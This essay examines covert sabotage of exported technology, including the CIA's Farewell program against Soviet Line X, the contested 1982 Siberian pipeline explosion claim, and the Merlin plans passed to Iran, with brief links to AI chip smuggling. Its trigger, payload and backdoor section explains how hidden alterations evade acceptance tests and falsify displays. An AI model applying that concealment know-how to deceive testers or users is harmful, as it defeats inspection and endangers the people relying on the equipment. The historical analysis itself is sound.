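# Covert sabotage of exported technology and its implications for AI security

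## What sabotage of exported technology is

Covert sabotage of exported technology means secretly altering a product that a rival state buys, steals or already uses, so that it fails or misleads its user while appearing genuine. During the Cold War, American officials planned such sabotage of computer chips and industrial goods bound for the Soviet Union. AI chips and AI models could now be sabotaged in the same way.

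In *Duping the Soviets*, an article published by the CIA, Gus Weiss (1996) described a crude precursor to the practice. Weiss had handled international economics on the staff of the US National Security Council. By his account, Line X, the KGB arm that collected Western science and technology, tried to obtain an embargoed computer through a dummy corporation set up for that one transaction. The US Department of Commerce found out, and officials intercepted the shipping container, replaced the computer with sandbags and enclosed a note.

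Interdiction means intercepting a shipment on its way to the buyer, altering it and sending it on. Sabotage requires the deception to last until the buyer depends on the product. Sending sandbags in place of a computer was interdiction but not quite sabotage, because the buyer would discover the switch on opening the container. In January 1982, Weiss proposed sabotage in this fuller sense to the director of the CIA, suggesting that the agency supply Soviet collectors with goods that would "appear genuine but would later fail".

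Covert sabotage differs from export bans, espionage and disclosed remote locks. Under an export ban, the seller refuses openly, so the buyer knows what it lacks and can look elsewhere or build its own. Espionage takes information, and a spy who has bugged a machine normally wants it to keep working. A manufacturer may also announce that it can lock a device remotely, for example if the customer stops paying. The customer can then refuse the terms, bargain over them or plan for an outage. Covert sabotage removes those choices. The victim's losses can also far exceed the price of the product, since a factory that installs a bad part may lose whatever the part was running.

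### How a ban produces a hidden buyer

Export controls are laws that forbid or license the sale of listed technology to listed countries or buyers. From January 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, described CoCom as an informal body with no underlying treaty. Its members had to decide unanimously, and only national law could punish a firm that broke the rules. The members kept one list of munitions, one of nuclear materials and equipment, and one of industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Most disputes were about the industrial goods.

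CoCom allowed exceptions to its embargo. A firm could ask its government to seek one, and of the 1,087 requests that members considered in 1977, they rejected only 31 (the United States objected in 30 of those). But a directive that President Nixon approved in March 1974, based on a study that Weiss ran, kept the most powerful Western computers out of Soviet hands altogether. Weiss concluded that Soviet engineers would now have to build their own machines and that Line X would have to make up the difference by espionage. *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (CIA, 1982) describes the same sequence. A Soviet state committee oversaw the legal purchase of uncontrolled technology, and when open or legal means failed, it tasked the intelligence services with getting the goods secretly.

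Much of this secret trade took the form of diversion, the illegal shipment of controlled but unclassified goods to buyers no government had approved. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) counted more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, at one time had more than 75 companies. In late 1983 he tried to move seven American VAX computers to the Soviet Union through front firms in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment, but some got through, according to the National Academies' review *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987). The Los Angeles Times, in *'Russians Sweating'* (1985), reported that a container with an American sonar inside was labeled "equipment for oil prospecting" in Göteborg and "ship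 parts" in Osaka, where Japanese customs agents seized it.

A buyer at the end of such a chain has few ways to protect itself. Legal Soviet customers could post "acceptance engineers" in Western factories as quality inspectors, often for a year or longer, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. A customer hiding behind a dummy firm can't visit the factory or check who handled the crate, and it can't return a faulty unit or sue over it without revealing where the unit went. It can still put pressure on the middleman. Xataka On's *The Secret of the Sabotaged Chips* retells a story from former FBI agents about an Austrian who sold subtly altered components to the Soviet bloc in the early 1980s. After Bulgarian intelligence intercepted a shipment, the Soviets demanded that he come to Sofia to explain. The FBI suspected a trap and ended the operation.

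This disadvantage has limits. Some of the traders who diverted goods also set up, tested and serviced them, so secret buyers did not always have to do this work alone. Traders who hoped for another contract also had reason to deliver goods that worked. Sabotage also does not require a ban, because a state can tamper with goods it sells openly.

Controls on AI chips have again led some buyers to hide their purchases from the maker. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders in June 2026 that anyone who built data centers from smuggled hardware would get no support or repairs from the company, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). Huang has an interest in making smuggling sound futile. The Next Web also reported that one Nvidia server model sells for about a million dollars on China's grey market, nearly double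 the US list price, and people who pay that presumably expect to get the machines running. The research group C4ADS (2026) found diverted chips and importers with opaque ownership in open records, and judged that its count almost certainly understated the trade. A large number of diverted chips may therefore be reaching users who cannot ask the maker to check them, though none of this is evidence that anyone has sabotaged those chips.

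### Four points of alteration

A saboteur can alter a product during design, manufacture or transit, or after installation. The stage determines who has to know about the sabotage and how far the damage spreads.

| Point | Who must cooperate | What carries the change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The engineers who draw the plans or write the code, and usually their employer | Every unit that follows the design, and perhaps the buyer's own copies |
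| Manufacture | Factory staff or a parts supplier | One batch or production run |
| Transit | Someone who gives access to the shipment, such as a carrier, a warehouse or customs; the maker may know nothing | The units in that shipment |
| After installation | A service technician or an insider at the site; possibly nobody, if the attacker can get in over a network | The machines that the attacker reaches |

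A supply-chain attack is tampering with a product, or with something it depends on, before the product reaches its user. The tampering can happen during design, manufacture or transit. Not every supply-chain attack is sabotage, because an attacker may instead plant a listening device and leave the product working normally.

A saboteur can do the most careful work at the design stage. William Safire, in a column reprinted by the Taipei Times (2004), described chips that American designers would make to pass Soviet quality tests and then fail in operation. Such work is hard to do without the industry that makes the genuine product, and Weiss wrote that American companies did help prepare the altered goods. Involving a company means that more people know about the sabotage, and it puts honest customers at risk unless the company keeps the altered product apart from its normal stock.

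A saboteur may not be able to track how far a flawed design spreads. The Soviet Union ran one program to acquire single samples and documents for their design ideas, and another to buy manufacturing equipment in bulk for its production lines. This suggests that a sabotaged sample could pass its flaw to every copy, while a sabotaged machine tool could spoil whatever it was used to make. However, copying was difficult even when the original was sound. The National Academies panel thought copying was generally unproductive for products like dense semiconductor chips, where success depends more on the manufacturing process than on what an engineer can see in the device.

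Interdiction needs fewer accomplices and can target a single buyer, but it requires knowing which container to open and when. The National Academies explained that customs inspectors seldom caught diverted goods because the volume of trade was huge, inspectors were few, and recognizing mislabeled equipment took technical skill. A saboteur without a tip-off has the same search problem and must also repack the goods so that nobody notices. Tampering after installation avoids these problems but requires access to the installed equipment. The middleman who sets up and services smuggled equipment seems an obvious recruit because the buyer already gives him that access.

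### Trigger, payload and backdoor

An altered product can pass inspection. Suppose a chemical plant buys an industrial controller, a small computer that runs machinery, to manage a cooling pump. The plant's engineers test it for 72 hours at every speed from idle to maximum, and it passes. But its software contains a hidden counter of running hours. After 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous use, the controller starts to drive the pump 8 percent faster than the operator's screen shows. Some weeks later the bearings fail. The logs show normal speeds, so the engineers blame the bearings and order better ones.

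The trigger is the condition that makes a hidden alteration act, here the 3,000th hour. It could also be a calendar date, a particular input or a physical reading such as a temperature. The payload is what the alteration does once triggered, here the excess speed together with the false display. The acceptance test covered 72 of the 3,000 hours, and the controller behaved exactly as a sound one would throughout. Testing for longer would expose this trigger but cause a four-month delay. The saboteur can also make the trigger harder to find by requiring two conditions at once, such as a date in winter and a full storage tank, which a tester is unlikely to produce together.

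The false display is as important to the sabotage as the excess speed. If the pump simply stopped, the engineers would immediately check the controller. Because it wears out while its readings look normal, they go to the bearing supplier instead.

Some alterations involve no code. A turbine shaft made of a slightly weak alloy passes a short test and breaks months later. Accumulated stress is the trigger and the fracture is the payload, although the saboteur can predict only roughly when the shaft will break.

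A backdoor is a hidden function that gives its maker access or control the user does not know about. Suppose the pump controller also accepts a secret password through its maintenance port. The maker could use it to read the plant's data, change the pump's speed or switch the controller off. A backdoor that allows remote shutdown is a kill switch. If the maker has disclosed the kill switch, it is the declared remote lock described earlier. The counter works without outside contact, but its author cannot call it off if relations improve or the controller ends up in a hospital. A backdoor lets its owner choose when to act and against which target, but it needs a route in, and a plant that keeps its controllers off any network may never provide one.

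### How strong the evidence is

People who carry out such operations rarely document them in public, and the accounts that emerge vary considerably in quality. Claims about these operations can be sorted into four grades. A claim is *admitted by the state* when the responsible government acknowledges it in an official statement or a released record. It is *shown by technical analysis* when engineers have examined the altered product or code and published findings that others can check. It is *reported from unnamed sources* when journalists vouch for informants whom readers cannot assess, and *claimed by one interested party* when its only source is someone who gains from the story.

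The grades describe the kind of evidence supporting a claim, and none of them guarantees that the claim is true. A government may admit to an operation in order to frighten a rival. Analyzing code can show what it does without establishing who wrote it.

One example of the grade for unnamed sources is a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some AI chip shipments at high risk of diversion to China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments* included Nvidia's reply that it does not install secret trackers in its products, which does not rule out officials adding them in transit. If the report is right, this was interdiction for surveillance, and the chips would still have worked.

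Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who published a memoir of the period, made a much larger claim. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage Helped Crush Soviet Economy* quotes him as writing that the Soviets "had no way of knowing which equipment was sound, which was bogus." Reed said that the CIA had approved publication of the details, but approval shows only that the agency was willing to see the story in print, not that it confirmed the story, let alone that Reed knew what Soviet engineers could tell apart. This remains a claim by one interested party.

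The evidence for the sandbag shipment is slightly weaker than a state admission. Weiss, a former official, described it in an account the CIA published, but he gave no date and cited no record. Later versions are more detailed but no better supported. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, credits US Customs with the interception and describes the goods as controlled electronics. The podcast Malicious Life describes a 1982 swap involving chip-making parts and about 6,000 pounds of sand. That may be a separate incident or the same one after years of retelling, so it would be a mistake to merge the two.

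Different claims about a single case can also deserve different grades. The evidence is usually strongest that officials planned to alter some goods, and gets weaker for the claims that they altered them, that the goods reached the buyer, and that the goods did harm. The victim knows most about the harm but has strong reasons not to disclose it. Even the victim's internal files may be unreliable. The National Academies panel cautioned that Soviet officials may have exaggerated their success in acquiring Western technology when they reported to their superiors. Such officials would have had little reason to record that they had bought defective goods.

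## The Farewell program and the Siberian pipeline claim

A saboteur who wants a rival to steal defective goods has to know what the rival is looking for. The CIA learned what the KGB was looking for through Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. Vetrov was an engineer in Directorate T, the KGB department that included Line X, and he evaluated the technology that Line X collected. By Weiss's count, he photographed and supplied 4,000 KGB documents, which French intelligence called the Farewell dossier.

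Later writers often conflate two claims about what the CIA did with the dossier. One is that the agency fed altered products to Soviet collectors, and the other is that altered software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

### The KGB's shopping list

Vetrov had served in Paris from 1965 to 1970. A friend there who worked for both a French electronics firm and the French counterespionage service helped him hide a drunken car crash from Soviet officials. Vetrov contacted this friend again in 1980 and offered to spy. According to Oleson, Vetrov was active from April 1981 to February 1982 and passed material by swapping shopping baskets with a French military attaché's wife in a Moscow market. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about the source at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, and the CIA had the papers by August.

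The documents named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and contained over 100 leads on people those officers had recruited. They also included Directorate T's reports on its goals, its achievements and the items it had not yet obtained. Weiss wrote that Line X had met two-thirds to three-fourths of its collection requirements, and the unmet ones were in effect a shopping list. The success rate may be inflated, as in other Soviet reports of this kind, but the list is easier to trust because an agency has to describe accurately what it wants its spies to find.

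Weiss gave examples of how Line X had worked since 1970. It put its people into official Soviet delegations, and in one agricultural delegation of 100, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Senior figures from the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit a watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip, which left the Defense Department no time to object. Weiss concluded that Soviet military and civilian research relied largely on Western work in radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors.

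### Weiss's plan and the altered goods

In January 1982, Weiss proposed to William Casey, the CIA's director, that American intelligence match the items on Line X's shopping list with its own altered versions. *Tech sabotage during the Cold War*, an excerpt from Reed's 2004 memoir, instead puts Weiss's approach to Casey in December 1981 and Casey's approach to the president in January 1982. Both Weiss and Reed wrote that Reagan was enthusiastic.

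A CIA project leader and his staff then studied the Farewell material, along with export license applications and other intelligence, and worked out how to get altered products into the KGB's collection channels. The FBI handled the work inside the United States and the CIA handled it overseas. According to Oleson, Casey briefed the secretaries of state, defense and commerce and the director of the FBI, but kept the plan from Congress and from White House officials who favored détente, since any of them could have blocked or leaked it.

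Weiss listed the results in a few lines. Altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, and the Soviets installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. Defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon passed along misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defense and tactical aircraft. Weiss also wrote that the Soviet space shuttle was a design that NASA had rejected. His notes cite a conversation with NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, apparently as the source for this claim.

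These goods would have done harm in different ways. A bad chip damages the equipment that contains it. By Reed's account, the chips failed only intermittently, and an intermittent fault is harder to diagnose than a complete failure. Defective plans would lead the Soviets to build a faulty plant at full cost and discover the problem only when it ran. False research data could cause engineers to spend years on an idea that cannot work, even if no equipment broke.

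Oleson adds a case from the historian Derek Leebaert, in which the president of Texas Instruments let the Soviets obtain one of the company's chip-testing machines, which had been altered, in Rotterdam. The machine worked properly only for the first few months. If the story is true, the tester was a clever target, because a factory relies on it to tell good chips from bad ones.

Weiss named no factory, gave no date for any failure and did not say how many altered items got through. He pointed to an earlier report in the trade magazine *Aviation Week and Space Technology* for the program's existence, and he also cited Peter Schweizer's 1995 book *Victory* in his notes. It is odd for a participant to rely on published accounts this way. He may have been keeping to what was already public, as former officials often must, but a reader can't tell which details he knew at first hand and which he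 took from the press.

### Whether exposure could have helped

Weiss also considered what would happen if a double agent told the KGB about the operation. He thought the United States "still could not lose". He reasoned that the Soviets, being suspicious, would probably question and reject everything Line X had collected, which would make this a rare intelligence operation that succeeded even when compromised.

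Suppose a Soviet factory gains $100,000 from each sound part that Line X brings it, loses $900,000 from each sabotaged one, and cannot tell them apart. Using the parts pays only if fewer than one in ten is bad. In general, a buyer should refuse the goods once the share of bad items exceeds *V*/(*V* + *L*), where *V* is the gain from a sound item and *L* the loss from a bad one. Weiss was therefore right that a little sabotage can make a large supply not worth using when a failure costs far more than the part is worth.

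But his conclusion also requires that the buyer cannot test the goods. Suppose 20 parts in 100 are bad, twice the share at which the factory should refuse them. If a test catches 15 of the 20, only 5 bad parts remain among 85, or about 6 percent, and the factory should use the parts that remain. In this example it could spend up to $35,000 testing each part and still come out ahead. Exposure would then impose a cost on the Soviets, perhaps a large one, without making them throw everything away. Weiss seems to have held this milder view. Oleson quotes a magazine profile by the journalist Alex French, which describes Weiss's idea that the KGB's customers would have to test and retest every unit, causing delays and blame.

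The Soviets also had reason to keep using stolen technology even if they distrusted it. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's science adviser, as saying that they were 15 years behind Western standards in microelectronics. A user with no good substitute gains more from a part that works, and so tolerates more risk. A double agent who exposed the operation might also reveal when it began. That would clear everything Line X had collected between 1970 and 1981 of suspicion, at least of sabotage under this program.

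Weiss left out some risks. If the KGB had learned that the Americans were doctoring exactly the items on its list, it would have asked who leaked the list, and Vetrov was still working in Moscow when Weiss made his proposal. Matt Bivens, a former editor of The Moscow Times, argued in a column for the paper that the Soviets could also have taken the matter to the United Nations or responded with sabotage of their own. Bivens took the pipeline explosion as fact, but his objection would apply even without it, for example if an altered turbine had killed a repair crew.

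In any case, mutual suspicion spread to an ally. Weiss wrote that by 1985 Mitterrand had come to believe that Vetrov was a CIA plant, sent to test whether France would share the intelligence he provided, and that Mitterrand dismissed the head of the French service because of this mistaken belief.

### "Never detected"

Weiss wrote that the program "was never detected". As a member of the National Security Council staff, he could have known whether the CIA had reported that the Soviets had discovered it. But he could not have known that they never did without a source in Moscow who saw how the altered goods performed and knew what the KGB concluded about them.

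Vetrov had been such a source, but in February 1982 he stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park. A court sentenced him to 12 years, the KGB then found out about his spying, and he was executed in 1983. Reed wrote that the first altered goods shipped "within a few months" of Reagan's approval in January, so Vetrov was probably in jail before Directorate T could evaluate any of them. The CIA may have had other informants, but Weiss mentioned none.

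Soviet silence does not settle the matter either. Reed argued that Moscow could not complain about faulty goods without admitting that it had stolen them. If he was right, the Soviets would have kept quiet whether or not they had found the sabotage.

Several people have said that the Soviets discovered the operation. Reed said that in 1985 the Soviets worked out what had happened. Oleson reports that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, told the KGB that someone was leaking information about Line X and that the Americans might be feeding it false shuttle data. He also reports that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, identified Weiss. Oleson took these details from a video documentary, which is a poor source for what the KGB knew. Weiss, writing in 1996, could not have known what Hanssen gave away, because the FBI did not arrest Hanssen until 2001.

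Soviet security services found computers that had been tampered with. Lieutenant General Nikolai Brusnitsin, deputy chairman of the Soviet State Technical Commission, described them in a short book on Western espionage, which the political scientist Thomas Rid summarized in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013). A forum thread begun by dont_shog_me_bro (2019), *Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982*, reproduces Rid's passage. Brusnitsin reported tracking devices in packages, added electronics that relayed data, and hidden features that destroyed a computer's software and memory. One of these was a virus in a computer that a West German firm had sold to a Soviet shoe factory. Nothing connects these finds to the Farewell program, but they show that Soviet inspectors looked for tampering and sometimes found it, and that at least one senior officer was willing to write about it publicly.

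The claim that the sabotage was "never detected" is also hard to reconcile with the larger successes that others have credited to the program. In a column that the Taipei Times reprinted, Safire wrote that the Soviets came to suspect the software the KGB had stolen over the years, which delayed the work of thousands of technicians. Reed called this general suspicion the intended endgame. But the Soviets would have had no reason to distrust the stolen software unless they had detected the sabotage or at least guessed at it. If they never did, the program's only gains came from the failures it caused, and Weiss gave no figures for those.

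The dossier's use in exposing Soviet spies is better documented than any use of it to sabotage goods. Casey sent his deputy to warn NATO governments, and Weiss wrote that they expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, which caused Line X to collapse in Europe. The collapse also closed the channel through which any sabotaged product would have traveled.

### Two accounts of a pipeline

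The pipeline explosion became public only in 2004, when newspapers reported on Reed's forthcoming memoir. The Moscow Times noted that writers had disclosed parts of the Farewell operation in 1986, 1995 and 1996, but never the pipeline sabotage. Reed had served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff but had no direct part in the operation, and he drew on Weiss's unpublished notes.

According to Reed, the Soviets wanted to automate a new pipeline to carry gas from the Urengoi field in Siberia to Western Europe. They bought early-model computers openly, but the United States refused to sell them the control software, so the KGB sent an operative to steal it from a Canadian supplier. Before the theft, US intelligence, with help from some Canadians, added a Trojan horse, which is harmful code hidden in a program that otherwise works normally. The software ran the pumps, turbines and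 valves properly for a while, then changed their settings until the pressure exceeded what the joints and welds could bear.

Reed wrote that the explosion was the largest non-nuclear one ever seen from space. Infrared satellites detected the heat, and American air defense officers feared a missile launch. The Air Force's intelligence chief estimated the blast at three kilotons, equal to 3,000 tons of TNT, but the satellites that watched for nuclear explosions had detected no electromagnetic pulse. According to Reed, Weiss then told his colleagues not to worry, but didn't explain why for another 20 years.

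| | Weiss, 1996 | Reed, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Americans altered | Turbines | Software that controlled pumps, turbines and valves |
| How the Soviets got it | Through Line X; no details | By theft from a Canadian supplier |
| What happened | The Soviets installed the turbines on a gas pipeline | Welds failed under excess pressure and the gas exploded |
| Date | None | Summer 1982 |
| Size | None | Three kilotons |
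| Basis | His own part in the plan, plus press reports | Weiss's notes, what Weiss told him, and his memory of the alarm |

The two versions describe different kinds of failure, so it seems unlikely that one is just a vaguer telling of the other. Turbines on a gas pipeline drive the compressors that push the gas along, so a turbine that breaks down reduces the flow. In Reed's version, the software instead raised the pressure until the pipe burst.

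Weiss may have left the software out in 1996 because it was still secret. He was writing for a CIA journal, and Reed obtained the agency's approval for his version only later. But Weiss openly described sabotaged military chips and factory plans, and it would be strange to conceal the operation's greatest success by describing a different act of sabotage against a pipeline instead. His memory may also have changed between the article and his last conversations with Reed, or he may have embellished the story. Weiss died in November 2003, a few months before the memoir came out, so nobody could ask him about the discrepancy.

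Many later accounts of the explosion add no evidence. Safire and the newspapers relied on Reed's book, and Oleson drew on Reed, Safire and others. Princeton CITP's *Safire*, a blog post about Safire's column, noted that nothing yet corroborated his account. Five accounts of the explosion may therefore all rest on Weiss's claim about its cause, as relayed by Reed.

### The calendar

Reed gave enough dates to check whether his story is consistent. Reagan approved the plan in January 1982, and shipments began within a few months. In a 2004 interview with *Wired*, Reed said that a time delay triggered the Trojan horse, which let the pipeline run normally for four or five months and then started a "pressure test" at much higher pressure.

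If the doctored software had left North America as early as March and run a pipeline from the day it shipped, the trigger would have fired in July or August. But somebody had to write the altered code before it could ship. The KGB then had to carry the software to the Soviet Union, and engineers had to check it, which Reed said they did, and install it at compressor stations in Siberia. An explosion at the very end of summer is barely possible on this schedule, and only if every step went unusually fast.

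The other dates given for the explosion also have problems. Safire put it in June, which would require the software to have been running by January or February, when Reagan had only just approved the plan. The National Security Archive, in *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion*, put it around Halloween. That leaves more time but contradicts Reed's account of a summer explosion, and the archive gave no separate source for the date. Such disagreement over the date of an event that supposedly alarmed the White House is a reason to doubt the claim.

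The claim also conflicts with the pipeline's construction dates. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, construction of the 4,500-kilometer Trans-Siberian line began in 1982 and finished in 1984. Reed wrote that the stolen software was operating "this whole new pipeline system", but there was no complete system for it to run in the summer of 1982. A line still under construction also could not have been earning the billions in hard currency that, according to Oleson, the Soviets lost when the explosion interrupted gas deliveries to Western buyers.

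A defender of the story could argue that the explosion happened on an older pipeline, since gas from Urengoi was already flowing to Soviet cities. This would solve the construction problem, but a blast there would have done less damage to the export earnings that Reed called a target. The argument would also raise the question of how the older lines worked.

### Whether software could have done it

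V. D. Zakhmatov worked on Soviet gas pipelines between Ufa and Tyumen for about 250 days a year from 1980 to 1982, with a team from a Ukrainian welding institute. The team cut out and replaced damaged sections, and he recalled helping respond to every major pipeline accident in those years. In a 2011 article with two co-authors, quoted at length in the dont_shog_me_bro thread, he wrote that he had never heard of the alleged Siberian pipeline explosion.

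Zakhmatov also argued that the sabotage could not have worked. Operators ran the pipelines mostly by hand, and computer control arrived only at the end of the 1990s. Even then, a dispatcher checked automatic commands before they took effect. More important, the pipelines had pressure relief valves, which Reed did not mention. These valves worked independently of the main control system and opened when the pressure got too high. To burst the pipe, the payload would have had to overcome the valves, which it could not reach.

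Some of this is open to challenge, because Zakhmatov's team repaired pipes and did not design control rooms, and a new export line might have had more automation than the lines he knew. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that by the early 1980s even small wastewater plants used programmable controllers. The Soviets are also unlikely to have bought computers and sought software for a pipeline unless they meant to automate it. But Reed's account requires a line that was both computer-controlled and carrying gas at high pressure by the summer of 1982. The older lines probably were not computer-controlled, and the new one was unfinished.

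The code would also have been hard to hide. Inside Story's review of Rid's book reported that technology experts thought a logic bomb (code that waits for a condition and then does damage) would have been almost impossible to conceal in the simple software of 1982. This objection is less persuasive than the one about relief valves. A short program is easier to check than a long one, but only for someone who has the source code and suspects sabotage. In Reed's account, the Soviets had just stolen software they badly wanted, so they may not have been suspicious.

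Zakhmatov rejected the three-kiloton figure too, arguing that gas in the open air cannot explode with such force. A large pipeline fire could still give off as much heat as three kilotons of TNT, but over minutes or hours and without a comparable blast. Three kilotons of TNT release about 12.6 trillion joules, the same energy as burning about 350,000 cubic meters of natural gas at roughly 36 million joules per cubic meter. A pipe 1.4 meters wide, at 75 times atmospheric pressure, holds that much gas in roughly three kilometers.

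If infrared satellites detected such a fire, an analyst might have estimated it to be that large. Reed's memory of an alarm at the White House may therefore be accurate, but it would show only that something burned in Siberia, not what caused it.

### The missing records

Reed wrote that there were no memoranda of the meeting with Reagan, or of the project as a whole, because intelligence officials did not trust the National Security Council's new computerized communication system.

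That could account for a missing plan, but the explosion should have left other records. By Reed's account, satellite operators, air defense officers and the Air Force's intelligence chief all responded to it without knowing that a secret operation was involved. They would have logged it like any other unexplained heat source. An order to write nothing down about the sabotage would not have prevented that, though any such records may still be classified.

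The National Security Archive, which uses freedom-of-information law to get government records released, said it had found no primary source or US government document on the explosion. It had filed requests and promised to report the results. The historian David Painter wrote in 2017 that he could not find independent confirmation, and he doubted Reed's grasp of Soviet geography and of how gas pipelines work. Oleson, writing in 2024, still knew of no confirming data from the US government.

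Newspapers of the time don't support Reed's account either. Rid pointed out that they regularly reported Soviet pipeline accidents in the early 1980s, but not this one. He judged the evidence too thin and questionable to count as a proven case of a logic bomb. Rid had a motive to dismiss the story, though readers can check his claims about the evidence. He was arguing that no cyberattack had yet amounted to war, and a software attack with the force of a small nuclear weapon would have been a counterexample.

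### What Soviet witnesses said

When the memoir appeared, Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region in 1982, called the American account "rubbish". In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he said that an explosion did occur that year, but in April, about 50 kilometers from the city of Tobolsk. A government commission blamed the builders, who had not put a bend in the pipe to absorb changes in temperature and had not weighted it down in marshy ground.

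On a warm day the pipe rose out of the swamp and expanded. In the cold of the night it shrank and snapped, giving off a spark that started a fire, which spread to a parallel pipeline 12 meters away. Pilots saw the fire from the air. Nobody was hurt. Chelyabinsk went without gas for a day, and crews rebuilt the damaged sections within a day. Neither pipeline was part of the export line to Western Europe.

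Pchelintsev was defending his old service and recalling events from 22 years earlier, but the cause he described is ordinary. The Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Damages Siberian Gas Pipeline*, a wire report, describes a blast near Norilsk in which a sharp drop in temperature destroyed two and a half miles of pipe. His account also includes details a researcher could check, such as the commission, the place and the day without gas in Chelyabinsk.

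If the satellites detected the Tobolsk fire, the timing rules out Reed's software as the cause. With a delay of four or five months, the software would have had to be in service by December 1981, before Reagan had approved any sabotage.

Pchelintsev also said that he knew of no other gas explosion in the Tyumen region that year. This counts against Reed's account, but the pipelines ran far beyond Tyumen, so a blast could have happened elsewhere. A second KGB veteran, Mikhail Leontyev, confirmed that undercover agents bought banned Western equipment. He also said that the KGB checked its secret purchases thoroughly, as a veteran of the agency would be expected to say.

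A third explanation is weaker than the other two. The journalist Vidisha Joshi, citing an unnamed source, wrote that an engineer kept raising the pressure in a leaking pipeline until a passing train ignited the gas. This account closely resembles the 1989 disaster near Ufa, when two trains passed through gas from a leaking pipeline, and may be a misdated version of it.

Reed at first defended the claim. He told *Wired* in 2004 that nobody should believe a Soviet commission and that former senior officials had vouched for Weiss, though they had vouched for Weiss's reliability and not for the explosion. By October 2010, when the journalist Kim Zetter interviewed him for her book *Countdown to Zero Day*, he was no longer sure. "Whether it was true or not I do not know," he told her. In the passage quoted in the dont_shog_me_bro thread, Reed remembers an event that puzzled the intelligence community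 but concedes that it may have had nothing to do with a Trojan horse.

### How well each claim is supported

The US government has come close to admitting the program. The CIA published an account by Weiss, who proposed it, in the agency's own journal, and Reed still told Zetter that the agency had run a major campaign to alter technology bound for the Soviets. Oleson, who had to revise his article to meet the CIA's redactions, also judged the operation real. However, no order has been released, no altered chip has been produced, and no Soviet record has been found that matches an item on Weiss's list. It is therefore reasonable to accept that the CIA altered goods and got some of them to Line X, but to treat the damage to chemical plants and a tractor factory as Weiss's claim alone.

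The claim that the pipeline was sabotaged comes from one interested party and was passed on by a colleague who later said he did not know whether it was true. It conflicts with Reed's own timetable, with the pipeline's construction dates and with how an engineer who repaired such pipelines remembered their controls. There probably was a large gas fire in Siberia in 1982, since a KGB officer with no wish to help Reed described one, but American software is unlikely to have caused it. A satellite log with a date and location would do more to settle the question than another memoir.

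## Flawed designs and rigged parts for Iran

In a later operation, the CIA passed Iran a corrupted design for a nuclear weapon component. Much more is on record about this operation than about the Farewell program. James Risen, a New York Times reporter, described it in his 2006 book *State of War*. The US government then prosecuted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, for leaking information about the operation to Risen. To win the case, the government declassified internal cables and called the operation's planners to testify.

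A jury convicted Sterling in January 2015, and he was in prison until January 2018, according to the case index in FAS's *USA v. Jeffrey Alexander Sterling*. He has always denied being Risen's source. Writing for the appeals court in *United States of America v. Jeffrey Alexander Sterling*, Diaz (2017) upheld all but one of the convictions and described the plans as "realistic but ultimately flawed". The state has therefore admitted the sabotage in this case, but the evidence that altered equipment was sold to Iran is much weaker.

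### Operation Merlin

Merlin was the CIA's name for a Russian engineer who had worked at a Soviet nuclear weapons plant and moved to the United States in the 1990s. His case officer approached him in November 1996 about working against Iran's nuclear program. The CIA wanted to learn how far Iran had got and eventually to supply something Iran needed "which will have faults", according to a January 1997 cable filed with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2015), but nobody had yet told Merlin about the faults.

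The agency chose to send plans because nobody would believe that an émigré had obtained such a closely guarded piece of a Russian weapon. A second Russian engineer helped a US national laboratory reconstruct the genuine design. That took nine months, and the lab spent another eight planting and testing flaws, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Leak trial of CIA whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling*. The specialists designed the flaws so that correcting one might cause new problems elsewhere. CIA officers hoped that Iran would waste time and money on the plans and lose faith in Russian designs. They also thought the parts list was specific enough that they could tell whether Iran had adopted the design, presumably from what it then tried to buy.

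In February 2000, Merlin took the plans to Vienna, where Iran had a mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The set was free but incomplete, and the Iranians were supposed to contact him and pay for the rest. According to his court testimony, reported in AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*, he thought the American contact address he had been given would look suspicious, so he left an email address instead. Nobody answered the door at the mission, so he put the envelope containing the plans in a mailbox and covered it with a newspaper.

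The Iranians never replied. Merlin testified that he and senior CIA officials considered the mission a success, but the only confirmed result was the delivery of the plans. There is no public evidence that an Iranian engineer ever studied them.

### Whether the plans could have helped Iran

Risen called the operation reckless and, according to the Foreign Policy Association's summary, argued that Iranian scientists might have drawn "valuable information from the blueprints while ignoring the flaws". A corrupted design has to be mostly right, or a competent engineer will throw it away, and the engineer can learn from the parts that are right. Even without finding every flaw, an engineer who suspects the plans are unreliable can use them to see what a working device involves and then check each step independently.

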